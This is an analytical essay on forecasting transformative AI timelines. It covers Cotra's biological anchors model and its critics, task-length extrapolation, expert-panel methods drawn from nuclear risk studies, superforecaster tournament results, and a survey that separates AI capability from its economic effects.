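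For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. In Alexander's rounded version, 10²⁰ animals, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10⁵ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. In the genome anchor, the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million), but it is trained over horizons of one to 32 years.

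| Anchor | Median requirement, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about a year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | none given | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. She put a 90% probability on the evolution anchor's compute, or less, being enough, and 80% on the same claim for the long-horizon anchor. That 80% consists of 35% for the three anchors that require the least compute, 30% for the medium-horizon anchor, which she found most likely, and 15% for the long-horizon anchor. She could see how somebody might defend a figure closer to one third instead of 80%, which suggests that the evidence constrained these numbers only loosely.

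Each anchor is itself a wide probability distribution, and Cotra combined them as a weighted mixture:

P(requirement ≤ x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … + w₆P₆(x),

where *P*ᵢ(x) is the probability under anchor *i* that *x* FLOP would be enough, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. If every anchor were a single number, the total would jump from 35% to 65% as *x* passed 3 × 10³⁴. Because each is spread out, the total rises smoothly. To get a forecast for any year, Cotra compared the compute that a developer could then afford with this distribution, after allowing for better algorithms. According to Epoch AI, the result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

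Alexander found that keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the model's median estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Those anchors do widen the spread. The medians in the table span 13 orders of magnitude, or about 33 years at 2.5-fold annual growth.

### Testing the split

A component is worth separating if people can measure it, if some identifiable group knows it well, and if a forecast of it resolves within a few years, so that forecasters learn whether they were right. Its definition also has to fit with those of the other components, so that the combined forecast doesn't count anything twice or leave anything out. Cotra's inputs vary widely in how well they meet the first three tests.

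| Input | Can people measure it? | Who knows it best? | When does a forecast resolve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute prices | Yes | Chip engineers and buyers | Every year |
| Willingness to spend | Mostly, though companies keep some costs private | Data centre financiers and AI companies | Every year |
| Algorithmic progress | On existing tasks only | Machine learning researchers | Within a few years, by retraining old and new models |
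| Compute requirement | No | Nobody, though specialists know some of its parts | Probably never |

The compute requirement may never resolve, even after transformative AI arrives. Cotra's estimate assumes 2020 algorithms, but whoever trains the first transformative model will use the algorithms available at the time. Nobody would have much reason to repeat the training with 2020 algorithms, at perhaps thousands of times the cost, to check the estimate.

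Some parts of the compute requirement suit specialists. Neuroscientists can study how much the brain computes, and machine learning researchers can measure how data needs grow with model size. But no field trains people to decide whether the evolution-based estimate deserves a weight of 10% or 25%. As a rough check, Cotra suggested that the models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, but Alexander wondered what task could be used to compare a StarCraft program with a honeybee.

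The 2020 cut-off keeps most algorithmic progress out of the requirement, but the definitions don't separate the two inputs completely. Cotra defined the requirement as what researchers could achieve with about two to five years of trying, so some improvements from the early 2020s could count in both inputs. She also expected researchers to find ways of shortening effective horizons by 2030 or 2040. This is also algorithmic progress, but in her model it would appear as a change in the weights on the anchors. She acknowledged that a more accurate version would move weight to the shorter horizons over time.

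Hardware and algorithms also overlap. Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, but this helps only if the training algorithm tolerates the lost precision. A hardware panel and an algorithms panel could both count the gain. A split can also omit a component, and Alexander points out that Cotra left out the length of training runs. Whether that is a gap depends on what spending means. The cost of one training run already reflects its length. Money spent on chips does not, since the same chips do twice as much computation in six months as in three, so a forecast based on chip spending needs run length as a fifth input. A finance specialist asked only about "AI spending" could reasonably give either number.

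### Do the anchors bear on the question?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue that begins with a forecast from 1988. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008 without producing strong AI. The hardware component of Moravec's forecast was almost exactly right, but his estimate of the compute required for strong AI left out training.

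Cotra did count training, but Yudkowsky had a more basic objection. The date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute an AI needs at each level of knowledge. People can plot the available compute on a graph, but Yudkowsky wrote that "we know almost nothing" about how much an AI needs at each level of knowledge. The brain is a single example, and evolution built it under different constraints, so an engineered mind may need a very different amount of computation.

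Cotra defended the estimate as a rough upper bound. If brute-force training of a brain-sized model would succeed, transformative AI should arrive by the time somebody can afford that training, and a cheaper method would only bring the date forward. She still treated the result as a central estimate, because other obstacles could cause delay. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary of the report, Holden Karnofsky mentions, for example, that developers might find it prohibitively hard to give a model enough attempts at a task such as scientific research. The upper bound also depends on brute force working at all, and the anchors provide no evidence for that.

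Yudkowsky's other objection was that a change of paradigm would bypass the calculation. If algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, he argued, the methods of 2006 should have been able to do anything AI could do in 2021 when given 50 times more compute. He thought this plainly false because those methods predated modern deep learning. A new paradigm could in principle need more compute, but he expected the next one to need less because it would learn less like evolution and more like a child.

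Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review collects several replies. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that new paradigms tend to appear once researchers have enough compute to experiment with, so compute remains a good guide to progress even when ideas matter. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with compute only up to a point, and that new algorithms let the improvement continue. Charlie Steiner was less convinced, writing that software can adapt to hardware and still change the compute needed for AGI by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

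Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, used chess to compare hardware and software progress. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so by this measure hardware matters more. But if the goal is to match 2015 play, software looks much more important, because no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old programs up to that level.

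The chess result supports part of Yudkowsky's objection. The rate of algorithmic progress depends on the level of performance at which people measure it, so a rate taken from an old benchmark may be the wrong input for the rest of the model. That doesn't make the whole calculation useless. Alexander's view is that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened by early 2026.

### A long model with a few important numbers

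Alexander reports a different objection from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that the model mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, the argument goes, somebody will be able to afford even the amount in the evolution anchor, so the biological details matter little. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from this one.

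Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". She had written that, of her four inputs, she spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and her forecast for it relied heavily on one study of image classifiers. In the formula, changing the doubling time for algorithms from one year to four, with everything else unchanged, lengthens the wait from 21 years to 35. This input later proved to be the furthest off. Cotra could have found specialists to forecast it, unlike the requirement that took up most of her effort.

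In his own experiment in 2022, Alexander changed the weights and several other settings, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift doesn't show that the inputs matter little, because some of his changes offset each other. He shortened the doubling time for algorithms to 1.5 years and lengthened the halving time for prices to 3.5, so the two together added 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.24 under Cotra's figures. A forecaster has to change the inputs one at a time as well as together to see which ones matter.

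*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a related criticism. Cotra gave the requirement a full probability distribution but entered prices, algorithms and spending as single guesses, so the final forecast left out uncertainty about those three. The critic thought that hardware would improve more slowly than she assumed and that a corrected forecast would be wider and later. A commenter replied that wider uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely, which seems right and is easy to miss when the correction is expected to move the forecast later.

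Cotra acknowledged these weaknesses. She called the numerical estimates "very much in flux" when she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She also published a template spreadsheet and urged readers to enter their own figures for prices, algorithms and spending, because she expected many of them to know more than she did. Specialists could therefore use their own estimates, but the report's headline forecast used hers.

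### Extrapolating task length instead

A newer kind of forecast tracks what AI can already do, so it doesn't need to estimate the compute requirement. The evaluator METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. This is different from Cotra's effective horizon, which describes the experience needed in training. According to Astral Codex Ten, by early 2026 AI systems could complete tasks that take people several hours and were close to completing tasks that take a day.

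The same division works here, with doublings in place of orders of magnitude:

time to threshold = log₂(target length ÷ current length) × doubling time.

Suppose the current time horizon is eight hours, or one working day, and doubles every four months. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take 4.4 doublings, or about 18 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take eight doublings, or about 32 months. In a real forecast, the starting point and doubling time would both come from repeatable tests, and evaluators could soon check a forecast of next year's time horizon.

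Forecasters still have to choose the target length. The *AI Futures Model* gives a rough guess that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten cautions that a length on METR's graph doesn't translate exactly into real work. In the example, though, choosing a year instead of a month adds only about 14 months to the wait, whereas moving from the short-horizon anchor to the long one in Cotra's framework adds more than 17 years.

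But the simpler forecast combines the effects of spending, chip prices and algorithms in one trend, so a chip engineer who expects a shortage in 2028 has no obvious way to include it. Including it requires a model of how task length depends on compute, like the one Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used to study a slowdown, and that brings back some of the components the simpler forecast had removed.

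## Choosing who estimates each component

Once a forecaster has split a question into parts, someone has to find people to estimate each part, prepare them, and decide how much to trust their answers. Most AI modellers have skipped this work, but nuclear safety analysts did it in the late 1980s.

### Panels for a reactor accident

The NUREG-1150 study covered five American nuclear power plants. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, the analysts responded to critics of a 1975 reactor safety study and reviewers of NUREG-1150's first draft by designing a new procedure for consulting experts.

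The final version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), divided the problem among seven panels of 3 to 10 experts. Two panels studied how often accidents would damage a reactor core. Three studied how such an accident would unfold and what forces it would put on the containment, the strong building around the reactor. Another studied how much force the containment could withstand, and the last studied how much radioactive material would escape.

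The panels' subjects formed a chain. One panel estimated how much hydrogen an overheating core would produce, and another the pressure if that hydrogen burned. The structural panel estimated the pressure at which the containment would fail, and the last panel the resulting release. In simplified form, the analysts calculated

risk = frequency of a fault × P(damage given fault) × P(course of accident given damage) × P(release given course) × harm from release,

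and added up the results over all the combinations. They repeated this 150 to 250 times for each plant, drawing new values for the uncertain quantities each time, to get a range of risks. Project staff also briefed some panels on what other panels had found. In the earlier example of a compute slowdown, a briefing like this would have warned the algorithms panel that its researchers were about to have less compute for experiments.

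The panels estimated only the quantities that were highly uncertain, mattered to the overall risk and had no widely accepted data behind them. The project's own analysts handled the rest. By those criteria, most of an AI forecast's panel budget should go to the compute requirement, which is also the component with the fewest obvious experts.

### Choosing, training and questioning the experts

Sandia National Laboratories sought panel nominations from more than 20 organisations, including reactor manufacturers, electricity companies, national laboratories and a state safety agency. It looked for people with publications or practical experience and for a variety of viewpoints, and wanted to exclude anyone with a stake in the findings. It did not fully succeed in excluding them, because the nine-member panel on events inside the reactor vessel included an engineer from Westinghouse, which built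 reactors, and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had ordered the study.

Excluding people with a stake in the forecast can also exclude what they know. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, describe how NUREG-1150 dealt with this. An employee of a pump manufacturer knew more than the panel about how a pump performed under severe stress. The employee testified but did not join the panel, whose members decided for themselves how much weight to give the testimony. The same arrangement would suit AI forecasting, since employees of AI companies know about unpublished techniques and training costs but may gain or lose from a forecast.

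Each panel began with half a day of training in probability, because a reactor engineer may never have had to express a belief as a probability distribution. The training ended with a 16-item quiz, and most of the experts discovered that they were overconfident. Analysts then presented the issues, and the experts had one to four months to study them, run calculations and look for more data. At a final meeting the experts discussed their methods but not their numbers, since people tend to move towards the group's opinion without noticing. Each expert then gave estimates in private, usually to two interviewers, one trained in eliciting probabilities and the other familiar with the technical subject.

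Much of the work was writing questions that everyone would understand the same way. Winkler and colleagues recommend imagining a clairvoyant, who should be able to answer the question without asking for more information. "How much will companies spend on AI in 2030?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask, for instance, whether to count salaries. They also advise asking only about quantities that somebody could observe, at least in theory. This allows questions about the price of a chip but rules out questions about Cotra's weights on her six anchors.

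### Weighting experts by their answers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave every member of a panel equal weight, citing studies in which this simple rule had performed best. The risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed an alternative in 1988, which Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*.

Besides the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The true value should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile about one time in ten. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would have a 7% chance of missing three or more and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. The method scores statistical accuracy with a similar probability that also takes into account how often the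 true value falls in each interval between the percentiles.

An expert could do well on accuracy alone by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores how informative, or narrow, the ranges are. It multiplies the two scores:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information,

and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, and another scores 0.05 and 2. Their products are 0.5 and 0.1, so the first gets 83% of the weight and the second 17%, despite having ranges that are twice as informative. In real panels, accuracy scores vary by several orders of magnitude and information scores only about threefold, so accuracy largely decides the weights.

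*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the experts passed a conventional 5% test of statistical accuracy. The researchers weighted the experts using about 80% of the calibration questions, then scored the combined estimates on the rest. The weighted combination beat an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies.

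They also checked whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would be expected to produce that result in only two or three.

These results come from the method's inventor. On the questions held back, performance weights did better overall because their ranges were narrower, although equal weights had a slightly better average accuracy score, 0.54 against 0.43. A user mainly worried about false precision might therefore prefer equal weights. Performance weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, seven experts each went from no weight to all of it depending on which questions the researchers held back.

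A hardware panel for an AI forecast would be easy to score this way, because chip prices and shipments constantly provide new calibration questions. Other components would be harder. Colson and Cooke repeat a warning that expert judgement is unsuitable for subjects with no relevant expertise or related measurements, and the compute requirement nearly fits that description. They also cite the view that nobody may have predictive expertise about outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour, and how much companies will choose to spend on AI is such an outcome.

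### Who supplied the numbers in AI models

None of the best-known AI models used a procedure like this. The table shows who set some of their inputs.

| Model | Component | Who set the number |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compute requirement | Cotra, partly from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation |
| Biological anchors | Algorithmic progress | Cotra, mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition |
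| Biological anchors | Compute prices | Cotra, from past price trends |
| Biological anchors | Willingness to spend | Cotra, from company finances and past megaprojects |
| Davidson's model | Growth of compute and algorithms | Davidson |
| GATE | Population growth | Epoch AI, by halving a United Nations figure |
| AI Futures Model | All parameters | Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, from some data and many guesses |

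Cotra knew that people in the semiconductor industry regularly wrote detailed forecasts of the quantities she needed for her chip price forecasts, but she said that she had not read them "nor interviewed any hardware experts on this question". She considered her price forecasts the most likely of all her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", meaning that someone could already have corrected them. Hiring a specialist is probably most useful for estimates like these.

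### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

The closest thing to a test of changing who makes the estimates came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on global risks who took part answered questions about threats to humanity and discussed them in teams. Three of the questions resembled inputs to the biological anchors model. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers to these into Cotra's spreadsheet in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post written with the institute.

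| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that spending afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of compute needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

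With these inputs, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The probability that a developer could afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The median was about 2065 using the most aggressive end of the superforecasters' ranges and after 2100 using the most conservative end.

The doubling time of spending made the most difference, followed by the halving time of prices. The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest training run would still cost only about $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra thought a project might spend $100 billion by 2040. Many superforecasters started from current costs, which some believed had been stable at about $10 million for years, and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra asked how much a large technology company could raise if it thought transformative AI was within reach. The superforecasters were more optimistic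 than Cotra about algorithms, but not by enough to offset their caution about spending.

The superforecasters' inputs replaced Cotra's estimates for the components that are easiest to measure. The tournament had no question about the compute requirement, which is the most important judgement, so that distribution was still Cotra's. Hadshar notes that the model is very sensitive to it. If the true requirement were near the low end, even the superforecasters' inputs would allow transformative AI very soon.

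### Similar questions with different answers

None of the tournament's questions exactly matched what Cotra's model needed. Its question about chip prices used the retail price at release, while Cotra assumed that large companies get discounts of a factor of two to three. The two figures for FLOP per dollar differ by a factor of 5.4. Hadshar thinks the discounts explain most of this difference, but they may explain less, because on a log scale a twofold discount covers about 40% of the gap and a threefold one about 65%. Cotra also expected chips to become more efficient specifically for machine learning, for instance by using less precise numbers, and the tournament's question left out such gains.

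For algorithms, the superforecasters predicted how efficiently AI would learn to classify images up to 2030. Cotra needed the rate of progress for a transformative task up to 2100, and had already slowed her estimate to allow for that difference. Hadshar applied a similar adjustment to the superforecasters' figure, raising it from 1.6 to about 2.7 years, and the results did not change much.

The spending question may have been clear enough. It covered unreleased models, which Cotra thought could cost two to eight times as much to train as published ones. The superforecasters never mentioned this in their written arguments, so they may have disagreed, overlooked the point or misread the rules. A private interview like those used for NUREG-1150 would probably have shown which.

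*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* runs into the same problem with another timeline model. It compares the same tournament answers with that model's inputs, and has to compare forecasts of the largest training run in 2024 with the model's estimate for 2023. When analysts reuse answers that forecasters gave for another purpose, the interface between components is only approximate, and part of any disagreement comes from wording. A modular forecast that commissions its own panels can avoid this by defining the interfaces before writing the questions.

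### How the forecasts turned out

By 2023, the most expensive training run to date had already cost more than the $35 million that the superforecasters had expected for 2024, but less than a tenth of Cotra's figure for 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Compute per dollar was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range and closer to Cotra's forecast, even though she had made most of her estimates two years before the tournament.

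By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so than the experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on four measures.

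| AI result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Results from climate technology weaken this argument for asking specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate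 technology. Their better results on AI may therefore owe as much to optimism about their own field as to knowledge.

Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, so asking several people mattered far more than which of the two groups they came from. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, so a specialist panel should be shown to beat the trend before anyone spends much on it.

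People who work on AI did better in a later survey with a shorter horizon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes typical participants as junior AI professionals who expect AI to match humans by 2040. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. But they were forecasting about a year ahead and had already seen the advances that surprised everyone in 2022, so their success doesn't show that they would have beaten the superforecasters in the tournament.

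Nobody has yet tested AI specialists on the inputs. Only five or six AI experts answered the tournament questions that fed into Cotra's model, too few for Hadshar to analyse separately. The pooled experts, who also included specialists in pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, tended to give inputs about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters did, but the two groups' median answers produced similar dates.

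### One group, two answers

After the tournament, the superforecasters also directly estimated the probability of transformative AI by 2070, and their median was 3.75%. Cotra's model gave about 35% using their own figures for prices, spending and algorithms.

Some of this gap comes from definitions. The survey defined transformative AI by economic growth, as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. Cotra's model covers only whether somebody can afford the training compute, which is an earlier step. The superforecasters also gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world as much. The three figures fit together if the compute leads to such AI 37% of the time, and such AI leads to the required growth 29% of the time:

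0.35 × 0.37 × 0.29 ≈ 0.0375.

Neither of those conditional probabilities is absurd, but the superforecasters never stated them. Based on the tournament discussions, Hadshar doubts that they would have accepted Cotra's compute requirement.

A defender of holistic forecasts can therefore argue that the direct answer accounts for obstacles the model leaves out, such as slow adoption, and for doubts about whether the anchors are meaningful. Using someone's chip price estimates in a model doesn't commit them to the model's other assumptions.

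A defender of modular forecasts can reply that the direct answers are inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that growth would exceed 15% at some point by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070. The experts were even less consistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Someone who had worked through the components would have been more likely to notice the inconsistency. The superforecasters' low figures for AI benchmarks also give some reason to suspect that 3.75% is too low.

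That suspicion applies to the modular answer too, since the same people supplied the spending forecast that so quickly proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. If beliefs about transformative AI follow the same pattern, weighting the forecasters by their accuracy, as Cooke does, would hardly change the group's average answer for 2070. Asking the same people for the two missing conditional probabilities and their own compute requirement would be more informative. If the assembled answer still differed from the direct one, they could then see which step they didn't believe.

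## Separating AI capability from its economic effects

The superforecasters' low growth forecasts after the 2022 tournament could have come from doubts about AI progress or about its effect on the economy. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to tell these apart. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public how far AI would progress by 2030, and what would happen to the US economy at each level of progress. The survey took eight hours on average.

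The Threshold 2030 conference shows why both questions are necessary. In October 2024, it brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters to Boston and gave them three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the most advanced one, AI outperforms people at all cognitive work, and some participants who wrote about it imagined unemployment of 40%. But their numerical forecasts for 2030 were close to conventional ones, with 9% fewer programmers and a modest rise in global unemployment. The organisers had asked participants to base these numbers on their own expectations, not the scenarios. Participants may have thought the advanced scenario was unlikely, or they may have expected its effects to come after 2030, and the forecasts can't show which.

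### Three levels of capability

A scenario can work as an interface if it describes AI's capabilities precisely enough for an economist to take them as given. Karger and colleagues wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030, with examples from several kinds of work.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student | Runs labs that quickly improve solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
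| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

According to the instructions, the scenarios describe capability, not adoption, which regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI might delay. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. These rules keep expectations of slow adoption out of the capability forecast. Without them, an economist who expected hospitals to adopt AI slowly might have given the rapid scenario a lower probability and then also lowered the growth forecast, counting slow adoption twice.

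The groups gave similar probabilities. According to Karger and colleagues, economists put the combined probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, AI experts at 62%, superforecasters at 55% and the public at 59%.

### Putting the halves back together

The table gives the economists' median forecasts in each scenario, along with the unconditional forecasts they gave when asked directly. The growth figures are five-year averages, for 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049.

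| Economists' median | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

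Weighting the 2030 growth forecasts by the economists' probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47,

or about 2.5%, the same as their direct answer. This match is less impressive than it looks. The researchers checked each person's conditional forecasts against the unconditional one and invited people whose answers conflicted to change them, so some of the consistency comes from the survey's design.

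Now suppose the economists became much more optimistic about AI and gave the rapid scenario 50%, the moderate one 40% and the slow one 10%. The forecast becomes

0.10 × 2.0 + 0.40 × 2.6 + 0.50 × 3.3 = 2.89.

More than tripling the probability of rapid progress adds only 0.4 percentage points to growth. Even certainty would bring the forecast only to 3.3%.

Averaging medians like this is an approximation. An economist might expect 2.4% growth without rapid progress and 10% with it, and give rapid progress a 14% chance. The weighted average is 3.5%, but the economist's median would probably stay below 3%, because the high-growth outcomes fill only the top seventh of the distribution. The AI experts' answers for 2050 show a similar gap. Their medians for the three scenarios were 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%. They gave the slow scenario about a 38% chance, so the weighted average must be at least about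 3.5%, however they divided the rest, but their direct median was 3.0%.

The reason the economists gave most often for expecting such small economic effects from AI that outperforms people at most tasks was slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. This fits the last row of the table, where they expect generative AI to assist with less than a quarter of work hours in 2030 even if progress is rapid. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

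The effects they forecast are still large by ordinary standards. In 2050, the share of adults working or looking for work is forecast to be 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million because the calculation is imprecise. But 3.5% growth would have a precedent, since the US economy grew by an average of 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973.

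### Where the disagreement lies

Two economists who forecast different growth rates may disagree about how far AI will progress, or about what that progress will do. To measure how much each kind of disagreement matters, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts into parts. For growth in 2030, they worked as follows:

1. Each economist had given a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for growth overall and for growth under rapid progress. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set.
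2. They then worked out what the economist must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. If growth averages 2.5% overall, and 3.3% in a rapid scenario with a 14% chance, it must average (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) ÷ 0.86 = 2.4% otherwise. A similar calculation gives the variance.
3. They pooled the economists' distributions. Drawing from the pool means picking a scenario, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution. Forecasters who think a scenario likely come up more often within it.
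4. They divided the variance of the pool into four sources, which add up to 100%.

The paper illustrates this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. The table shows their results beside those of the real economists.

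| Source of variance | Invented pair, growth 2030 | Economists, growth 2030 | Economists, labour force participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about effects, given capability | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects, given capability | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about capability | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about capability | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

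Unlike the invented pair, who disagree mainly about how capable AI will be, the economists disagree mainly about its effects. For growth in 2030, disagreement about effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance in their forecasts, and disagreement about capability for 0.3%. Most of the variance comes from individual economists being unsure what growth would be even if they knew how capable AI was.

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a social media thread that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities, but that figure is the sum of both rows. Nearly all of it comes from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and they could all be equally uncertain without disagreeing.

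The 0.3% also doesn't mean that the economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less, while another quarter gave it 20% or more. The derivation in the paper's appendix implies that

variance from disagreement about capability = (difference in expected growth between scenarios)² × variance of the forecasters' probabilities.

The published shares imply that rapid progress adds about 1.0 percentage point to expected growth and that the economists' probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.08. The product of the squares is 1.0² × 0.08² = 0.0064, compared with a total variance of about 2.2. For the invented pair, the growth difference is 5.4 points and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the product is about 100 times larger. Disagreement about AI contributes little to the variance in the economists' growth forecasts largely because they think AI will have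 little effect on growth.

The method has some weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Each scenario bundles several abilities together, so two economists who both chose "rapid" could have had different AI systems in mind. If they then forecast different growth rates, the calculation would count some of their disagreement about capability as disagreement about economic effects. The researchers think this accounts for little of the result, because those who departed from the scenario descriptions did so in much the same way, usually assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

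The categories are also coarse. One economist might expect progress that barely qualifies as rapid, while another expects progress far beyond the description. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also means that any disagreement over which of the two is more likely is counted in the "effects" row. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because median growth in the two scenarios differs by only 0.6 points. Moving 30 points of probability from one to the other changes expected growth by about 0.2 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points among the economists' growth forecasts within the combined scenario.

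Finally, some answers were impossible to reconcile. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and their standard deviation for growth is 3 points under rapid progress but only 1.5 points overall. The rapid scenario alone would contribute 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 to the total variance, but the total is only 1.5² = 2.25, so the remaining variance would have to be negative, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues report that 11% to 21% of the economists' fitted distributions were incoherent, depending on the question, although an appendix table gives lower figures, including 7% for growth in 2030. They excluded these distributions. The incoherence may come from the person's beliefs or from the curve that the researchers fitted to them.

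### Is the dispute about AI or economics?

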